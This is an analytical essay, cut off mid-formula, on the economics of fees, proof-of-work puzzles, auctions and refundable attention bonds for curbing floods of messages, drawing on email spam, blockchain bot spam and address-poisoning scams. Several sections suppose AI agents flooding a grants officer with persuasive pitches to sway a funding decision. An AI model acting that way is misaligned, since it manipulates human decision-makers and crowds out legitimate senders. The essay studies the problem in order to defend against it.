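A filter that is 99.9% accurate on both kinds of email flags 99.9% of the spam and 0.1% of the rest, so spammers do about 1,000 times as much work per message. Gardner-Stephen suggested an hour's work for each suspect message. A spammer's machine could then send 24 a day, while legitimate senders would do an average of only 3.6 seconds of work per email. (Ten million hijacked machines could still send 240 million spam emails a day between them, although the paper gives the total as 24 million.)

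If the filter wrongly flags a legitimate message, the sender loses an hour of computing time but can still get the message through. The filter can therefore use a much lower threshold than one that deletes mail, perhaps requiring a puzzle whenever the chance of spam reaches 5%. But the advantage depends heavily on accuracy, and drops from about 1,000 to about 20 with a filter that is 95% accurate.

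Both of these schemes need a good filter before they can set a price. In the discussion below the CircleID commentary, its author asked, "If you have to do all the same stuff anyway, why bother?" Gardner-Stephen's gentler treatment of mistakes is a partial answer, but it would have required changing the protocol that mail servers use, and it would have been fully effective only if most of the world's servers took part.

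### Postage in the laboratory

These calculations model senders as machines with a budget. Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University and Shyam Sunder of Yale tested how people respond to being charged for email. In experiments described by the Yale Daily News, groups of participants, some of them Yale undergraduates, solved an electronic crossword and earned money for correct answers and speed. They could email each other questions and answers. Some paid a flat rate, while others paid a small amount per message.

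Players who paid per message sent fewer messages to fewer people and read a larger share of the ones they received. They also earned less from the game, and Sunder thought the price might have been the reason. This is plausible, because nobody in the game was a spammer and some of the unsent messages would presumably have helped someone find an answer. Kraut warned that too high a price could hinder communication.

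Kraut, Sunder and colleagues (2005), in *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, reported two laboratory experiments in which postage again made senders more selective. The recipients did not treat the amount paid as a sign of importance, though it might have helped them decide what to read, because a sender who pays more presumably thinks the message matters more.

This result weakens the case for letting senders bid for attention, as does a later experiment by Hsieh, Kraut, Hudson and colleagues (2008). They found that markets for communication could leave people better off overall, but that one fixed price could do better than a system with variable prices and screening. Theorists had earlier favoured the more elaborate designs, partly because they assumed that using them would take no time or effort.

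A crossword game among cooperating players, who had little reason to deceive each other, is very different from receiving email from strangers. Still, the experiments give some evidence that even a small price changes how many messages people send, including messages that others would have wanted.

### Goodmail and the success of filters

At Davos in 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would stop being a problem within two years. Campus Technology's *Pay Per Send* (2004) explained that he was counting on electronic postage, and pointed to a startup called Goodmail that had patented a version of it.

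Goodmail charged only companies it had approved, not everyone who sent email. Seltzer (2006) explained in *Goodmail Is a Much Misunderstood Solution* that Goodmail first checked who a company was and whether it met certain standards of good behaviour. Each message the company then paid to send carried an encrypted token and appeared in the inbox with a blue-ribbon icon.

AOL and Yahoo announced in early 2006 that they would use the system. According to BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*, bulk senders would pay between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message for direct access to inboxes. Others could still send bulk email for free, but it would have to get past the spam filters.

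The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned in *"Certified Mail" Allows Mass Mailers to Bypass Spam Filters* that free delivery could get worse, leaving charities and small businesses with increasingly unreliable service. When Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Roadrunner joined the scheme, EFF reported that the two providers had since promised to keep their free lists of approved senders.

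Marshall Van Alstyne, a professor of management at Boston University, told BU Today that the fee would reduce fraudulent email but probably increase advertising, because honest advertisers would gladly pay a penny to reach an inbox. Van Alstyne preferred to have strangers post a small refundable bond, a form of stake.

Yahoo ended its deal with Goodmail in February 2010. Yahoo's mail product manager said the company could offer the same thing itself and have more control, MediaPost reported in *Yahoo Ended Goodmail Systems Deal Early This Year*. Goodmail closed a year later. Co-founder Daniel Dreymann told the trade press that a buyer had withdrawn at the last minute and that Goodmail could not sustain its losses, according to Netimperative.

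Atkins (2011), who runs an anti-spam consultancy, argued in *Goodmail Shutting Down* that the more basic problem was that companies with good mailing practices were already reaching the inbox, so the small improvement in delivery was not worth the price. Goodmail had even given the service away to some companies' customers, but few of them adopted it.

Goodmail charged legitimate senders to skip spam filters, which became less valuable as the filters made fewer mistakes. Spammers never had to pay, so Goodmail's failure is weak evidence against postage in general.

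Filters were also easier to adopt than postage or puzzles. An email provider could install a filter without asking senders to change anything, whereas a provider that demanded payment or proof of work on its own would have turned away email from nearly everyone else. Proof of work was still not widely used when Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* came out in 2007, although Microsoft was developing a system called Penny Black.

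Spam filters worked fairly well. Laurie and Clayton cite tests in which the best commercial products reduced spam to 6 messages for every 100 legitimate ones. Spammers were then sending almost 200 for every 100 legitimate ones, so this was a reduction of about 97%. A new payment system would have had to improve on this enough to justify rebuilding email.

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam still cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 lost for every dollar of spam revenue, and Rao and Reiley thought the losses would have been much larger without private investment in anti-spam technology.

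### From spammers to AI agents

Laurie and Clayton's argument depended on requiring a puzzle for every email, so a business that wrote to 500 customers a day had to solve 500 puzzles. An overseer who sets puzzles for only one inbox avoids much of this problem, because few legitimate senders write to the same grants officer hundreds of times. The doctoral student with a question about eligibility would solve one puzzle, and six minutes of background computing would hardly matter.

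But a puzzle designed to reduce spam across the whole internet would do little to protect one officer. At 346 seconds per message, a single machine can send 250 pitches a day to the same address. If the foundation can read 60 messages a day and receives 40 honest ones, those 250 pitches would cut the chance that the student's message is read to about 21%. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, sending them would cost the flooder $1 a day.

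An AI agent could also earn more per message than a spammer did. With a response rate of 0.003% and a mortgage lead worth $50, a spam email brought in an average of 0.15 cents. An agent that sells a $25 service to one recipient in a thousand earns 2.5 cents per message, about 17 times as much. On a machine that costs $1 a day, a puzzle would have to take 36 minutes to cancel out those earnings. An agent trying to influence a large grant would have far more to gain.

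Agents may have a greater hardware advantage than spammers did. Many run in data centres, while the people competing with them for attention may be writing on phones. Hashcash is especially vulnerable because Bitcoin uses a similar puzzle, and manufacturers now make chips built to solve it. Memory-bound puzzles would narrow the hardware gap. An agent can also wait for a puzzle to be solved without getting impatient, unlike a person who wants to send a question and close the laptop.

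Stolen computing matters less for agents whose operators pay for the computing they use. At Laurie and Clayton's prices, an iLands agent with 23 cents a day could afford the 346-second puzzles for about 57 messages, if it spent nothing on writing them. Proof of work would limit such an agent more than it limited a spammer with a million hijacked computers. But a company that pays its agents' computing bills removes that limit, and criminals can run agents on hijacked machines.

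Gardner-Stephen's proposal works poorly with AI agents if filters cannot distinguish an agent's pitches from messages the overseer wants. A filter that classified only 70% of each kind correctly would flag 70% of the unwanted messages and 30% of the wanted ones. Flooders would then do little more than twice as much work per message as legitimate senders, compared with 1,000 times as much in the original proposal.

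Back described how a server can issue a fresh puzzle for each request, which prevents anyone from solving puzzles in advance, and can make the puzzles harder when traffic is heavy. This suits overseers whom agents contact through a website or programming interface rather than by email. Under heavy load, though, senders get through roughly in proportion to their computing power. Back acknowledged that this favours people with fast processors.

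If the difficulty were raised to an hour of computing per message, 1,000 pitches would take 1,000 hours, which 42 machines could do in a day for $42. The student would have to leave a computer running for an hour to ask one question.

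## What fee would stop an agent that gains from persuading?

A system can charge senders computing time or money, but the charge stops a message only if it exceeds what the message is worth to the sender. A question about eligibility may be worth a few dollars, while a message that might sway the decision on a large grant can be worth hundreds.

### What one more message is worth

A spammer who writes to strangers has about the same chance of a sale with each message. An agent that keeps writing to one overseer does not, because every message changes how much the next one can add. Let *V* be what a favourable decision is worth to the agent's operator, *P*(*n*) the chance of getting it after *n* messages, *c* the cost of producing a message and *f* the fee. The agent gains by sending another message as long as

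*V* × [*P*(*n* + 1) − *P*(*n*)] > *c* + *f*.

Suppose the grants officer is deciding who gets $100,000, and an agent is writing on behalf of one applicant. Its *n* messages succeed with probability

*P*(*n*) = 0.2(1 − e^(−0.01*n*)).

The chance of persuasion starts at zero and approaches 20%, with each message closing about 1% of the remaining gap. The first hundred messages bring it to 12.6%, but the second hundred add less than five percentage points. After *n* messages, the next one is worth about $200 × e^(−0.01*n*). That is $200 at the start, $74 after 100 messages and $10 after 300.

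These numbers are only illustrative. A real officer might stop listening after the third message, or hold the flood against the applicant.

If each message costs a cent to produce and nothing to send, the agent sends about 990 messages. The table shows the effect of a fee, ignoring the production cost.

| Fee per message | Messages sent | Chance of success | Total fees | Expected gain after fees |
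|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 530 | 19.9% | $530 | $19,370 |
| $10 | 300 | 19.0% | $3,000 | $16,000 |
| $100 | 69 | 10.0% | $6,900 | $3,100 |
| $200 | 0 | 0% | $0 | $0 |

Raising the fee from $1 to $10 removes 230 messages but lowers the agent's chance of success by less than one percentage point, because the agent gives up its least useful messages first. The increase would save the officer a lot of reading but do almost nothing to protect the decision.

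The student gains much less from writing than the agent does. If an answer is worth $5 to the student, any fee above $5 stops the student from writing, while at exactly $5 the agent still sends about 370 messages. A much lower fee may also stop the student. If the officer reads 60 messages a day at random, and the agent's 530 arrive on the same day as 40 honest ones, the student's message has roughly a one-in-ten chance of being read. Sending it is then worth only about 53 cents, so even the $1 fee is too high.

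### When a small fee is enough

In this example, a fee of one five-hundredth of what the decision is worth stops the agent completely. A $5 fee, the most the student would ever pay, therefore stops any agent with $2,500 or less at stake.

| Value of the decision | Fee that stops every message | Messages sent at a $1 fee | Messages sent at a $5 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $1 | 0 | 0 |
| $2,500 | $5 | 161 | 0 |
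| $10,000 | $20 | 300 | 139 |
| $100,000 | $200 | 530 | 369 |
| $1 million | $2,000 | 760 | 599 |

If the stakes grow tenfold, an agent that the fee doesn't already stop will send 230 more messages. Raising the fee tenfold removes those 230 messages, so the fee must rise in proportion to the stakes to keep the number of messages from growing, and the student's $5 fee is fixed.

A very persuasive agent is hard to stop with a fee, but it has less reason to send many messages. If each message closed about 10% of the remaining gap instead of 1%, the first would be worth nearly $2,000 to the agent, and only a fee of about that size would stop it from sending any. A $1 fee would still limit it to about 76 messages.

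Some overseers may respond only to large numbers. Suppose an elected board ignores a campaign until it receives 1,000 comments, which give the campaign a 20% chance of winning $100,000. Fewer comments would achieve nothing, so the organiser compares the cost of all 1,000 with the expected gain of $20,000, and sends none if the fee is above $20 each. Fees are more promising against this kind of campaign because the organiser has to pay for all the comments before they have any effect. Still, at $1 each, the more than 20,000 comments sent to Southern California's air-quality board would have cost a little over $20,000, which many industries could afford.

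### Spammers need many sales, persuaders need one decision

An agent that sells a $25 service to one recipient in a thousand earns an average of 2.5 cents per pitch, so a 3-cent fee would make its campaign lose money however many messages it sends. The same fee would do little to deter the agent seeking the grant, because winning the grant would cover the fees for every message that led up to it.

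Bulk deception can earn very little. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) traced 2,539 cryptocurrency addresses that fraudulent emails had asked people to send money to. Only 215 of them received a payment, and the total over nearly eight years was $414,979, or about $163 per address. If the senders had emailed each address to 10,000 people, a fee of 2 cents a message would have cost them more than they collected.

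The old proposals for penny postage on email do not carry over easily to persuasion, because they relied on spam being worth less per message to its sender than ordinary mail. An agent trying to win a large grant gains more per message than an ordinary sender such as a student, so a uniform fee drives out the student first.

### A price that rises with each message

The student and the agent do differ in how many messages they want to send, so an overseer could charge 10 cents for a sender's first message and double the price for each one after that. The student would pay 10 cents for a question, or 70 cents for a question and two follow-ups. The agent would still gain by paying $102.40 for its eleventh message, but it would stop there because the twelfth would cost $204.80, more than the message is worth to it.

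The agent would have paid $204.70 for 11 messages and a 2% chance of success. No single fee in the earlier table works nearly as well without also stopping the student from sending messages.

Steeply rising prices favour people who write rarely over legitimate senders who write often. If the price started at 10 cents and doubled with each message, a university office that asked 12 questions for 12 students would pay $409.50. If the price instead rose by 10 cents with each message, the office would pay only $7.80, but the agent would send about 220 messages and have a nearly 18% chance of success.

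The overseer also has to decide when the price resets. If it returns to 10 cents every morning, five messages a day cost $3.10, and an agent can send 150 in a month for $93. The overseer must also be able to tell when different accounts belong to the same sender, since a new account would start again at 10 cents.

### Auctioning the officer's time

Setting a fee requires some idea of how much senders stand to gain, but an auction does not. The officer could read only the 60 messages with the highest bids each day and charge the highest losing bid for each one.

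The agent's sixtieth message is still worth about $111 to it, so it outbids 40 students who each value a slot at $5. It takes all 60 slots at $5 each, spending $300 for a 9% chance of the $100,000. The agent sends fewer messages than it would under a $5 fee, but the officer hears from nobody else.

The price would be higher with two agents working for rival applicants. If both bid what each slot was worth to them, they would take 30 slots each and pay about $148 per slot. The officer would collect nearly $8,900 a day and would at least hear from both applicants, but the student would have no realistic chance of an answer.

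Auctions work well when the sender who gains most from being read also has the most useful thing to say. An officer trying to judge applicants fairly has little reason to assume that, and could instead fill some slots by lottery, provided each sender gets only one ticket.

### A model of congested attention

Economists have worked out when a charge on messages benefits senders and readers taken together. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, modelled a large number of senders who each decide whether to send one message, and a reader who opens some of the messages at random. If the reader opens *φ* of the *n* messages, each has a *φ*/*n* chance of being read. Senders with the most to gain write first, and others join until the last one only just breaks even:

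(*φ*/*n*) × gain from being read = cost of sending.

The reader opens messages until the effort of opening one more equals the average benefit of a message. Senders ignore the messages that theirs displace, and the reader stops without considering the loss to senders whose messages go unread.

For example, suppose 1,000 people might write, their gains from being read are spread evenly between $0 and $10, and the reader opens 60 messages. At 10 cents a message, about 857 people write and each has a 7% chance of being read. At $1, about 375 write and the chance is 16%. Being read is then worth an average of about $8.10 to the senders whose messages are opened, up from $5.70. The sender with the most to gain is no worse off at the higher fee, because the better chance of being read makes up for the extra 90 cents.

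Anderson and de Palma show that when readers leave some messages unopened, a small tax on sending raises the total benefit to senders and readers, counting the tax revenue. If readers would open more messages than they get, a small subsidy raises the total benefit instead. The tax can even increase the number of messages people read, because they expect better ones. Kraut and Sunder's crossword players behaved in roughly that way, reading a larger share of their messages when sending cost money.

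A tax alone cannot achieve the best outcome, because readers would still open too few messages. Achieving it would also require some reward for reading. If readers set their own prices, they would tend to charge too much, as any monopolist would.

The case for the tax assumes that the senders who gain most are at least as useful to readers as the others. Anderson and de Palma also consider what happens when they are less useful, and call the result "Gresham's law of junk mail", after the saying that bad money drives out good. High-profit senders keep writing until the chance of being read is too low for anyone else to bother. If their messages are bad enough, readers stop opening anything. A higher charge makes this worse, because the remaining useful senders have less to gain and so leave first.

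The agent and the student fit this second case. The agent also breaks the assumption that nobody sends more than one message. Under the model's conditions, a second copy of a message is useful only if nobody reads the first. If each copy has a 6% chance of being read, the second is worth 94% as much as the first.

### Bots that already pay for every attempt

Blockchains are a large natural test, because automated senders have paid per transaction on them for years. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together, and senders pay a fee for the computation each transaction uses. Ethereum is one of the largest blockchains, and Base, Optimism and Arbitrum are cheaper, faster networks built on top of it.

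Much of the spam there comes from trading bots. When somebody's trade moves a price on one exchange, the first bot to buy there and sell elsewhere can keep the difference. On the cheaper networks, bots cannot see other people's pending trades, so they blindly submit transactions that check for a price gap and do nothing if there isn't one.

*MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, by Flashbots, a group that designs systems for ordering transactions, describes a successful attempt on Base that earned 12 cents and paid 2 cents in fees. The same bot made about 350 failed attempts for every success. In a sample of a million blocks (batches of transactions) from February 2025, such bots used about 56% of Base's computing capacity but paid only 14% of its fees. Two operators produced more than 80% of the spam.

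In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2026) counted nearly 1.4 billion transactions between September 2023 and July 2025 whose only effect on the record was that the sender paid a fee. These made up 37% of transactions on Base and 24% on Optimism, but only 2.6% on Ethereum, where fees are much higher. Fees are probably not the whole reason, because bots on Ethereum can also use services that test a transaction privately and submit it only if it succeeds.

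Pahari and colleagues found that this kind of speculative trading lost money on average once they counted the fees on failed attempts. They could explain its volume without assuming that every operator calculated correctly, because a few large successes can keep a losing strategy going for some time. A fee just high enough to make spam unprofitable may therefore leave more of it than theory predicts.

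### Why spam grows with the prize

Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, modelled bots competing for the same opportunity. Suppose it is worth *r* and the bots make *S* attempts in random order. The opportunity is equally likely to appear before all of them, after all of them or in any of the gaps between, which makes *S* + 1 possible places. The bots miss it only if it appears after the last attempt. Their attempts are therefore worth *r*/(*S* + 1) each on average, and bots keep joining until this falls to the fee *f*:

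*S* = *r*/*f* − 1.

With a $10 prize and a 10-cent fee, the bots make 99 attempts. Doubling the fee cuts that to 49. Spam disappears only when the fee is as large as the prize. These figures assume there is room for everyone; when capacity is scarce, the spam also pushes up the price.

*Timing Games* (Mazorra, Schlegel and Mamageishvili, 2026) reaches almost the same answer with a different model, in which each bot chooses when to act and how often without knowing when the opportunity will appear. The expected number of attempts is always between *r*/*f* − 1 and *r*/*f*, and no bot makes a profit on average.

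The problem is considerably worse when agents compete than when a single agent seeks the grant. If many applicants' agents competed for the $100,000, and each message worked like a lottery ticket, a $100 fee would leave about 1,000 messages instead of 69. Together, the applicants would spend nearly the whole value of the grant trying to win it. An officer weighs arguments rather than drawing lots, but the calculation shows why competition can keep messages coming long after a lone sender would have stopped.

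In a related model from *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025), the total number of copies sent by *N* competitors is the prize divided by the cost of a failed attempt, multiplied by (*N* − 1)/*N*. Two rivals together send half as many copies as an unlimited number would, so adding more rivals can at most double the total.

Whoever collects the fee may also have a conflict of interest about ending the flood of messages. In Wang and colleagues' model, spam never reduces a network's fee revenue and often increases it. An email provider that sold access to other people's inboxes would have a similar conflict, although an officer who loses hours to the flood would have less of one.

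### What a minimum fee did on Base and Arbitrum

In December 2025, Base introduced a minimum price for computation, which it had raised four times by late February. For each step, Wang and colleagues compared the average daily capacity used by spam and by all other activity over equally long periods before and after. Prices are in gwei, or billionths of an ether, Ethereum's currency.

| New minimum price (gwei) | Days compared on each side | Change in spam | Change in other use |
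|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 13 | −40% | +9% |
| 0.0005 | 36 | −55% | +19% |
| 0.001 | 11 | +104% | −6% |
| 0.002 | 17 | +48% | −6% |
| 0.005 | 9 | −20% | −3% |

Spam's share of the capacity in use fell from 27% before the first fee increase to about 10% after the last, and mostly stayed below 10% from March to June 2026. Ordinary use grew after the first two increases, so the fee does not seem to have put many people off. These conditions favour a small charge, because a bot that fails hundreds of times for each success pays the fee on every attempt, while a person making a payment hardly notices an extra fraction of a cent.

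The two rebounds came after the minimum price had risen. Wang and colleagues suggest that prices on the exchanges may have been more volatile in those weeks, creating more opportunities. That would fit the formula, in which doubling the prize cancels out doubling the fee. But it is hard to separate the effect of the fee from everything else happening in the market, because the periods were so short and there was no comparison group.

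Arbitrum doubled its minimum price in January 2026. If bots had been paying exactly the minimum and the prizes had stayed the same, spam would have fallen by about half under the model. Spam was actually 23% lower over the next 90 days than in the 90 days before. Other use was 16% lower, so spam's share fell only from 21.5% to 20%. Three short-lived programs, two of them apparently from the same operator, produced 45% of February's spam. A fee that discourages most senders can still fail to protect an overseer from one that gains enough to keep sending messages in bulk.

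Adding capacity made the spam problem worse on Base. Between March 2024 and the peak in June 2025, while the network was expanding, spam grew 184-fold and other use 11-fold. In Wang and colleagues' model, spam takes a growing share of each addition to capacity until there is room for everyone willing to pay the minimum fee. They recommend that networks stop expanding before that point. An overseer who adds AI readers to cope with a flood of messages might attract even more, because each message would be more likely to be read.

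### What an auction did on Arbitrum

Arbitrum began auctioning priority in April 2025 through a system called Timeboost. Every minute, the highest bidder wins a 200-millisecond head start and pays the second-highest bid. The system was meant to make bots compete by bidding instead of by sending many copies of the same transaction.

Capponi and Zhu compared Arbitrum with four other networks for two months before and after the launch. Rapid repeats of identical transactions fell by about 0.7 standard deviations relative to the other networks, and revenue rose by a similar amount. Only Arbitrum adopted the auction, so some other change there could have contributed, but the result is what their model predicts. Selling priority openly makes sending extra copies less worthwhile for everyone who loses the auction.

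*The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Ferreira Torres, 2025), a longer study with less encouraging results, followed 494,608 auctions up to April 2026. Three companies won 99.74% of them. About 30% of transactions in the priority lane still failed, compared with roughly 13% of all Arbitrum transactions after the lane's launch. The overall failure rate was about a percentage point lower than before the launch, so some spam may have disappeared and some may have moved into the priority lane.

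The two biggest bidders also began buying access from the third company, which resold its head starts one transaction at a time. As those two bid less often in the auction, the average price per minute fell from between $10 and $30 to $5.65. Applicants seeking a grants officer's attention could likewise buy reading slots through a common agent, and the price would then be a poor measure of how much the attention was worth to them.

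### Deception at several dollars a message

Address poisoning is closer to an agent writing to an overseer than trading bots are, because it succeeds only if a person makes a mistake. Trading bots compete with each other and don't try to persuade anyone. Blockchain addresses are long, and many wallets show only the first and last few characters. A scammer creates an address that looks like one the victim has paid before, then sends a worthless or tiny transfer so that the lookalike appears in the victim's transaction history. The victim may later copy that address from the history and send money to the scammer.

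*Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) found that trading spam, the speculative probing that fills cheaper networks, is almost absent from Ethereum. Address poisoning is still common there. Pahari and colleagues found that it accounts for 53% of the Ethereum transactions that ran successfully but changed nothing.

Scammers pay substantial fees to send poisoning transactions, which aim to trick people into sending money to the wrong address. *Dissecting Payload-based Transaction Phishing on Ethereum* (2024) identified 888,744 of these transactions, which cost about 4,023 ether in fees over some 300 days. If an ether is worth $2,000, that is roughly $9 per transaction. Ordinary spam would be unprofitable at that price, but a scammer can afford many failures if one victim eventually sends a large sum.

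Scammers can also spread the cost of a transaction by putting several fake transfers in it, according to *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026), which counted 56.4 million poisoning transfers in two and a half years. The 888,744 transactions in the earlier study reached more than 3.1 million addresses, so the $9 cost per transaction falls to about $2.60 per potential victim.

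## Does a refundable stake do better than a fee?

A fee costs the student as much per message as it costs a scammer, but a refundable stake can cost the scammer more, because the recipient reads the message before deciding whether to return the money. Marshall Van Alstyne, who preferred a refundable bond to Goodmail's fee, helped work out the economics. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) calls the arrangement an attention bond.

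### How an attention bond works

1. The recipient publishes a price, φ.
2. A stranger who wants to write deposits that amount with the message. The mail system destroys messages from strangers that arrive without it.
3. The recipient reads the message and then keeps or returns the deposit, as he or she sees fit.
4. If the recipient wants to hear from the sender again, he or she adds the sender to an approved list. Approved senders write for free.

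Suppose the recipient keeps the deposits of a certain kind of sender with probability *p*. Writing then costs that sender an average of

*b* = *p*φ

on top of *c*, the cost of sending. A sender who would gain *s* from being read writes only if

*s* > *c* + *p*φ.

Senders know what their messages contain before recipients read them. A sender who expects to lose the deposit can therefore decide not to send the message, which saves the recipient from reading it.

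### Why a bond can beat a perfect filter

Loder and colleagues compared the bond with an imaginary free, error-free filter that blocks every message worth less to the recipient than the time it takes to read. If a message would gain its sender $20 but take 50 cents' worth of the reader's time, the filter blocks it, even though both would be better off if the sender paid the reader a dollar to read it.

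Suppose 100 strangers can each send one message for free. Their gains from being read are spread evenly between $0 and $10. Each message's value to the reader, after subtracting reading time, is spread evenly between −$3 and $1 and is unrelated to the sender's gain.

| Rule | Messages read | Reader's gain | Senders' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free sending | 100 | −$100 | $500 | $400 |
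| Perfect filter | 25 | $12.50 | $125 | $137.50 |
| $1 bond, always kept | 90 | $0 | $405 | $405 |
| $5.50 bond, always kept | 45 | $202.50 | $101.25 | $303.75 |

A reader free to choose would set the bond at $5.50, which maximises the reader's gain net of the harm from messages. The best bond for everyone together is $1, the average harm a message does to the reader. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that recipients may overcharge in this way and deter messages worth sending.

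In this comparison the reader always keeps the bond, so it works as a fee paid to the reader, and the refund does not contribute to its advantage over the filter. The total also counts every sender's gain as a benefit to society, but when applicants compete for one grant, one applicant's gain is another's loss. A grants officer also should not keep applicants' money, and without those payments, the 45 messages sent under the $5.50 bond would leave the officer $45 worse off. The perfect filter would be better for an overseer in that position, if anyone could build one.

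### When unwanted senders pay more

The refund matters once there are different kinds of sender. The recipient has to set one price for all strangers, but can keep some senders' deposits more often than others'. Let *S* be the most that a certain kind of sender can gain from a message, and *R* the average value of such messages to the recipient after reading time. In Loder and colleagues' model, the recipient does best by taking an average of

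½(*S* − *c* − *R*)

per message from that kind of sender. Comparing good senders (G) with bad ones (B), the bad ones pay more if

*R*<sub>G</sub> − *R*<sub>B</sub> > *S*<sub>G</sub> − *S*<sub>B</sub>.

The condition is that the gap between good and bad messages in average value to the recipient must exceed the gap between good and bad senders in what they stand to gain. Suppose good messages are worth $4 to the recipient and bad ones −$1, a gap of $5. If good senders can gain up to $6 and bad ones up to $3, the condition holds, and when sending is free the recipient takes an average of $1 from good senders and $2 from bad ones. If good senders can gain up to $20, the condition fails, and the recipient takes $8 from them because they can afford it.

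The agent seeking the $100,000 grant meets this condition easily. Its first message is worth about $200 to it and the student's is worth $5, so the right-hand side is −$195. But meeting the condition means only that the agent pays more than the student, which it can afford to do. Under the formula, the recipient would take about $100 per message from the agent, which would still have 69 messages worth sending. A recipient who makes money from lost deposits has little reason to price out a sender who keeps losing them.

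Protecting the decision takes something stricter. The expected cost must be more than the agent's gain, *g*<sub>B</sub>, and less than the student's, *g*<sub>G</sub>. Some stake can achieve both only if

*p*<sub>B</sub>/*p*<sub>G</sub> > *g*<sub>B</sub>/*g*<sub>G</sub>.

This condition fails when an agent has a great deal to gain. If the officer keeps 90% of deposits on unwanted messages and 5% on wanted ones, the left side is 18. But the agent's first message is worth 40 times as much to it as the student's is to the student, so no stake can stop the agent without also stopping the student. For a stake to work, the officer would have to wrongly keep fewer than about one in 44 deposits on wanted messages.

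Still, a refundable stake can be a much stronger deterrent than a fee. A $5 fee, the highest the student would pay, stops every message from an agent with $2,500 or less to gain. A refundable stake multiplies that $2,500 limit by *p*<sub>B</sub>/*p*<sub>G</sub>.

| Unwanted deposits kept | Wanted deposits kept | Largest stake the student would risk | Largest decision it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
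| 50% | 50% | $10 | $2,500 |
| 70% | 30% | $17 | $5,800 |
| 90% | 5% | $100 | $45,000 |
| 99% | 1% | $500 | $247,500 |

An officer whose judgments are no better than chance gets no more from a stake than from a fee. If the officer judges accurately, the limit rises steeply, but so does the deposit. The table assumes that a student who would pay $5 for an answer also has $500 to spare and would deposit it at a 1% risk of losing it.

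### When the agent persuades the judge

With a smaller stake of $10 and the same 90% and 5% chances of losing it, the expected cost is $9 for an unwanted message and 50 cents for a wanted one, so the student writes. The flooder's next message is worth about $200 × e^(−0.01*n*) after *n* messages, so it stops when that value falls to $9, at about 310 messages. By then it has lost about $2,800 in deposits for a 19% chance of the grant.

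The officer the flooder is trying to persuade also decides whether to refund the stake. If the flooder's messages are good enough to pass as wanted, the expected cost drops to 50 cents per message, and it sends about 600 for only about $300. Its chance of winning hardly changes, since the first 310 messages already produced most of that chance, but the officer has nearly twice as much to read.

An independent judge would help, especially if the test were narrower than whether a message was convincing. For example, the foundation could return one deposit per applicant and keep the deposits on any repeat messages. The flooder would then lose nearly every deposit no matter how well it wrote, as long as the judge could tell that all 310 messages came from the same operator.

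A flood also leaves staff with more messages than they have time to judge. Suppose the 310 arrive on the same day as 40 honest ones, and the foundation's staff read 60 at random. If the foundation returns the deposits on unread messages, the flooder risks money on only about 53 of its 310, and loses less than $500. If it keeps those deposits, the student has an 83% chance of losing $10 without anyone having read the question. The foundation could instead hold every deposit until somebody reads the message, but with 40 honest messages still arriving each day, clearing the backlog would take about two weeks.

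The approved list is another weak point, because an agent could send one excellent message, get its deposit back along with approval, and then send the other 599 for free. Recipients would need a way to withdraw approval quickly or limit how many messages it covers.

### Who keeps the money

A recipient who keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to reject good messages. The mechanism allows the officer to keep the student's $10 and still answer the question and add the student to the approved list. The student has already paid and would probably write again.

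Loder and colleagues give four reasons why recipients might return deposits anyway. Recipients can use a refund to show the sender that they want to continue. A public record of refunds attracts senders who would otherwise find the deposit too risky. Recipients may have to compete for a limited number of good senders. And two people who expect to exchange many messages can save themselves trouble by dropping deposits.

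These reasons are stronger between business contacts than between a foundation and a student, because the foundation has plenty of applicants and the student may never write again. A published refund rate is probably the most useful of the four, because it would let a stranger estimate *p* before depositing anything.

The recipient could also give forfeited deposits to charity, an idea Loder and colleagues credit to an anonymous reviewer. The officer would then gain nothing by rejecting a message, but would no longer be paid for reading bad ones. An officer in a hurry might return every deposit to avoid complaints, and the stake would then not deter senders.

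John Levine, who writes about email policy, thought the whole idea was unfortunate and argued in *Attention Bonds Email* (2008) that putting real money into email would attract fraud. Fake banks could vouch for deposits they would never pay, and swindlers could trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. AI agents looking for work would be obvious targets. A swindler who advertised a fake job and required a $1 deposit from each applicant could collect $10,000 from 10,000 agents.

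Levine had other objections. Email had no reliable way to confirm who sent a message, and if it had one, reputation systems could deal with spam more directly. Handling the payments would be expensive. PayPal was then processing about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that bonds on just one email in a hundred would require roughly a thousand times as many. A deposit of a couple of dollars could also shut out people in poorer countries, many of whom had no bank account.

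Loder and colleagues partly addressed some of this in their 2006 paper. They agreed that any realistic solution would need strong proof of identity, but thought identity alone would not be enough. In their model, recipients who want real mail can set a bond too low for impostors to bother copying. They also conceded that people might join just to collect deposits. Anyone with no real mail to lose can profit from even a small bond. Their comparison with filters leaves out the cost of processing payments. Levine later discussed the scheme at length with Loder at a conference and remained unconvinced.

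### Stakes in markets for AI agents

Payments have become easier since then, at least for software. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes x402, a system launched in May 2025 that lets programs pay for online services automatically. The paper examines when a stake keeps an AI agent honest if it sells services under an identity it can abandon.

In their model, an agent with a good reputation attracts business worth *v* in each period and posts a fraction κ of that business as a stake. If it stays honest, it earns a fee *f* on every dollar it handles. If it cheats, it takes a share θ of the clients' money once, loses its stake, and starts again under a new identity. Locking up the stake costs an honest agent a fraction *a* of it in each period, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere. Income in the next period counts for β times as much as income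 now.

If reputation changes very slowly, and leaving aside the cost of improving quality, staying honest forever is worth

(*f* − *a*κ)*v* / (1 − β),

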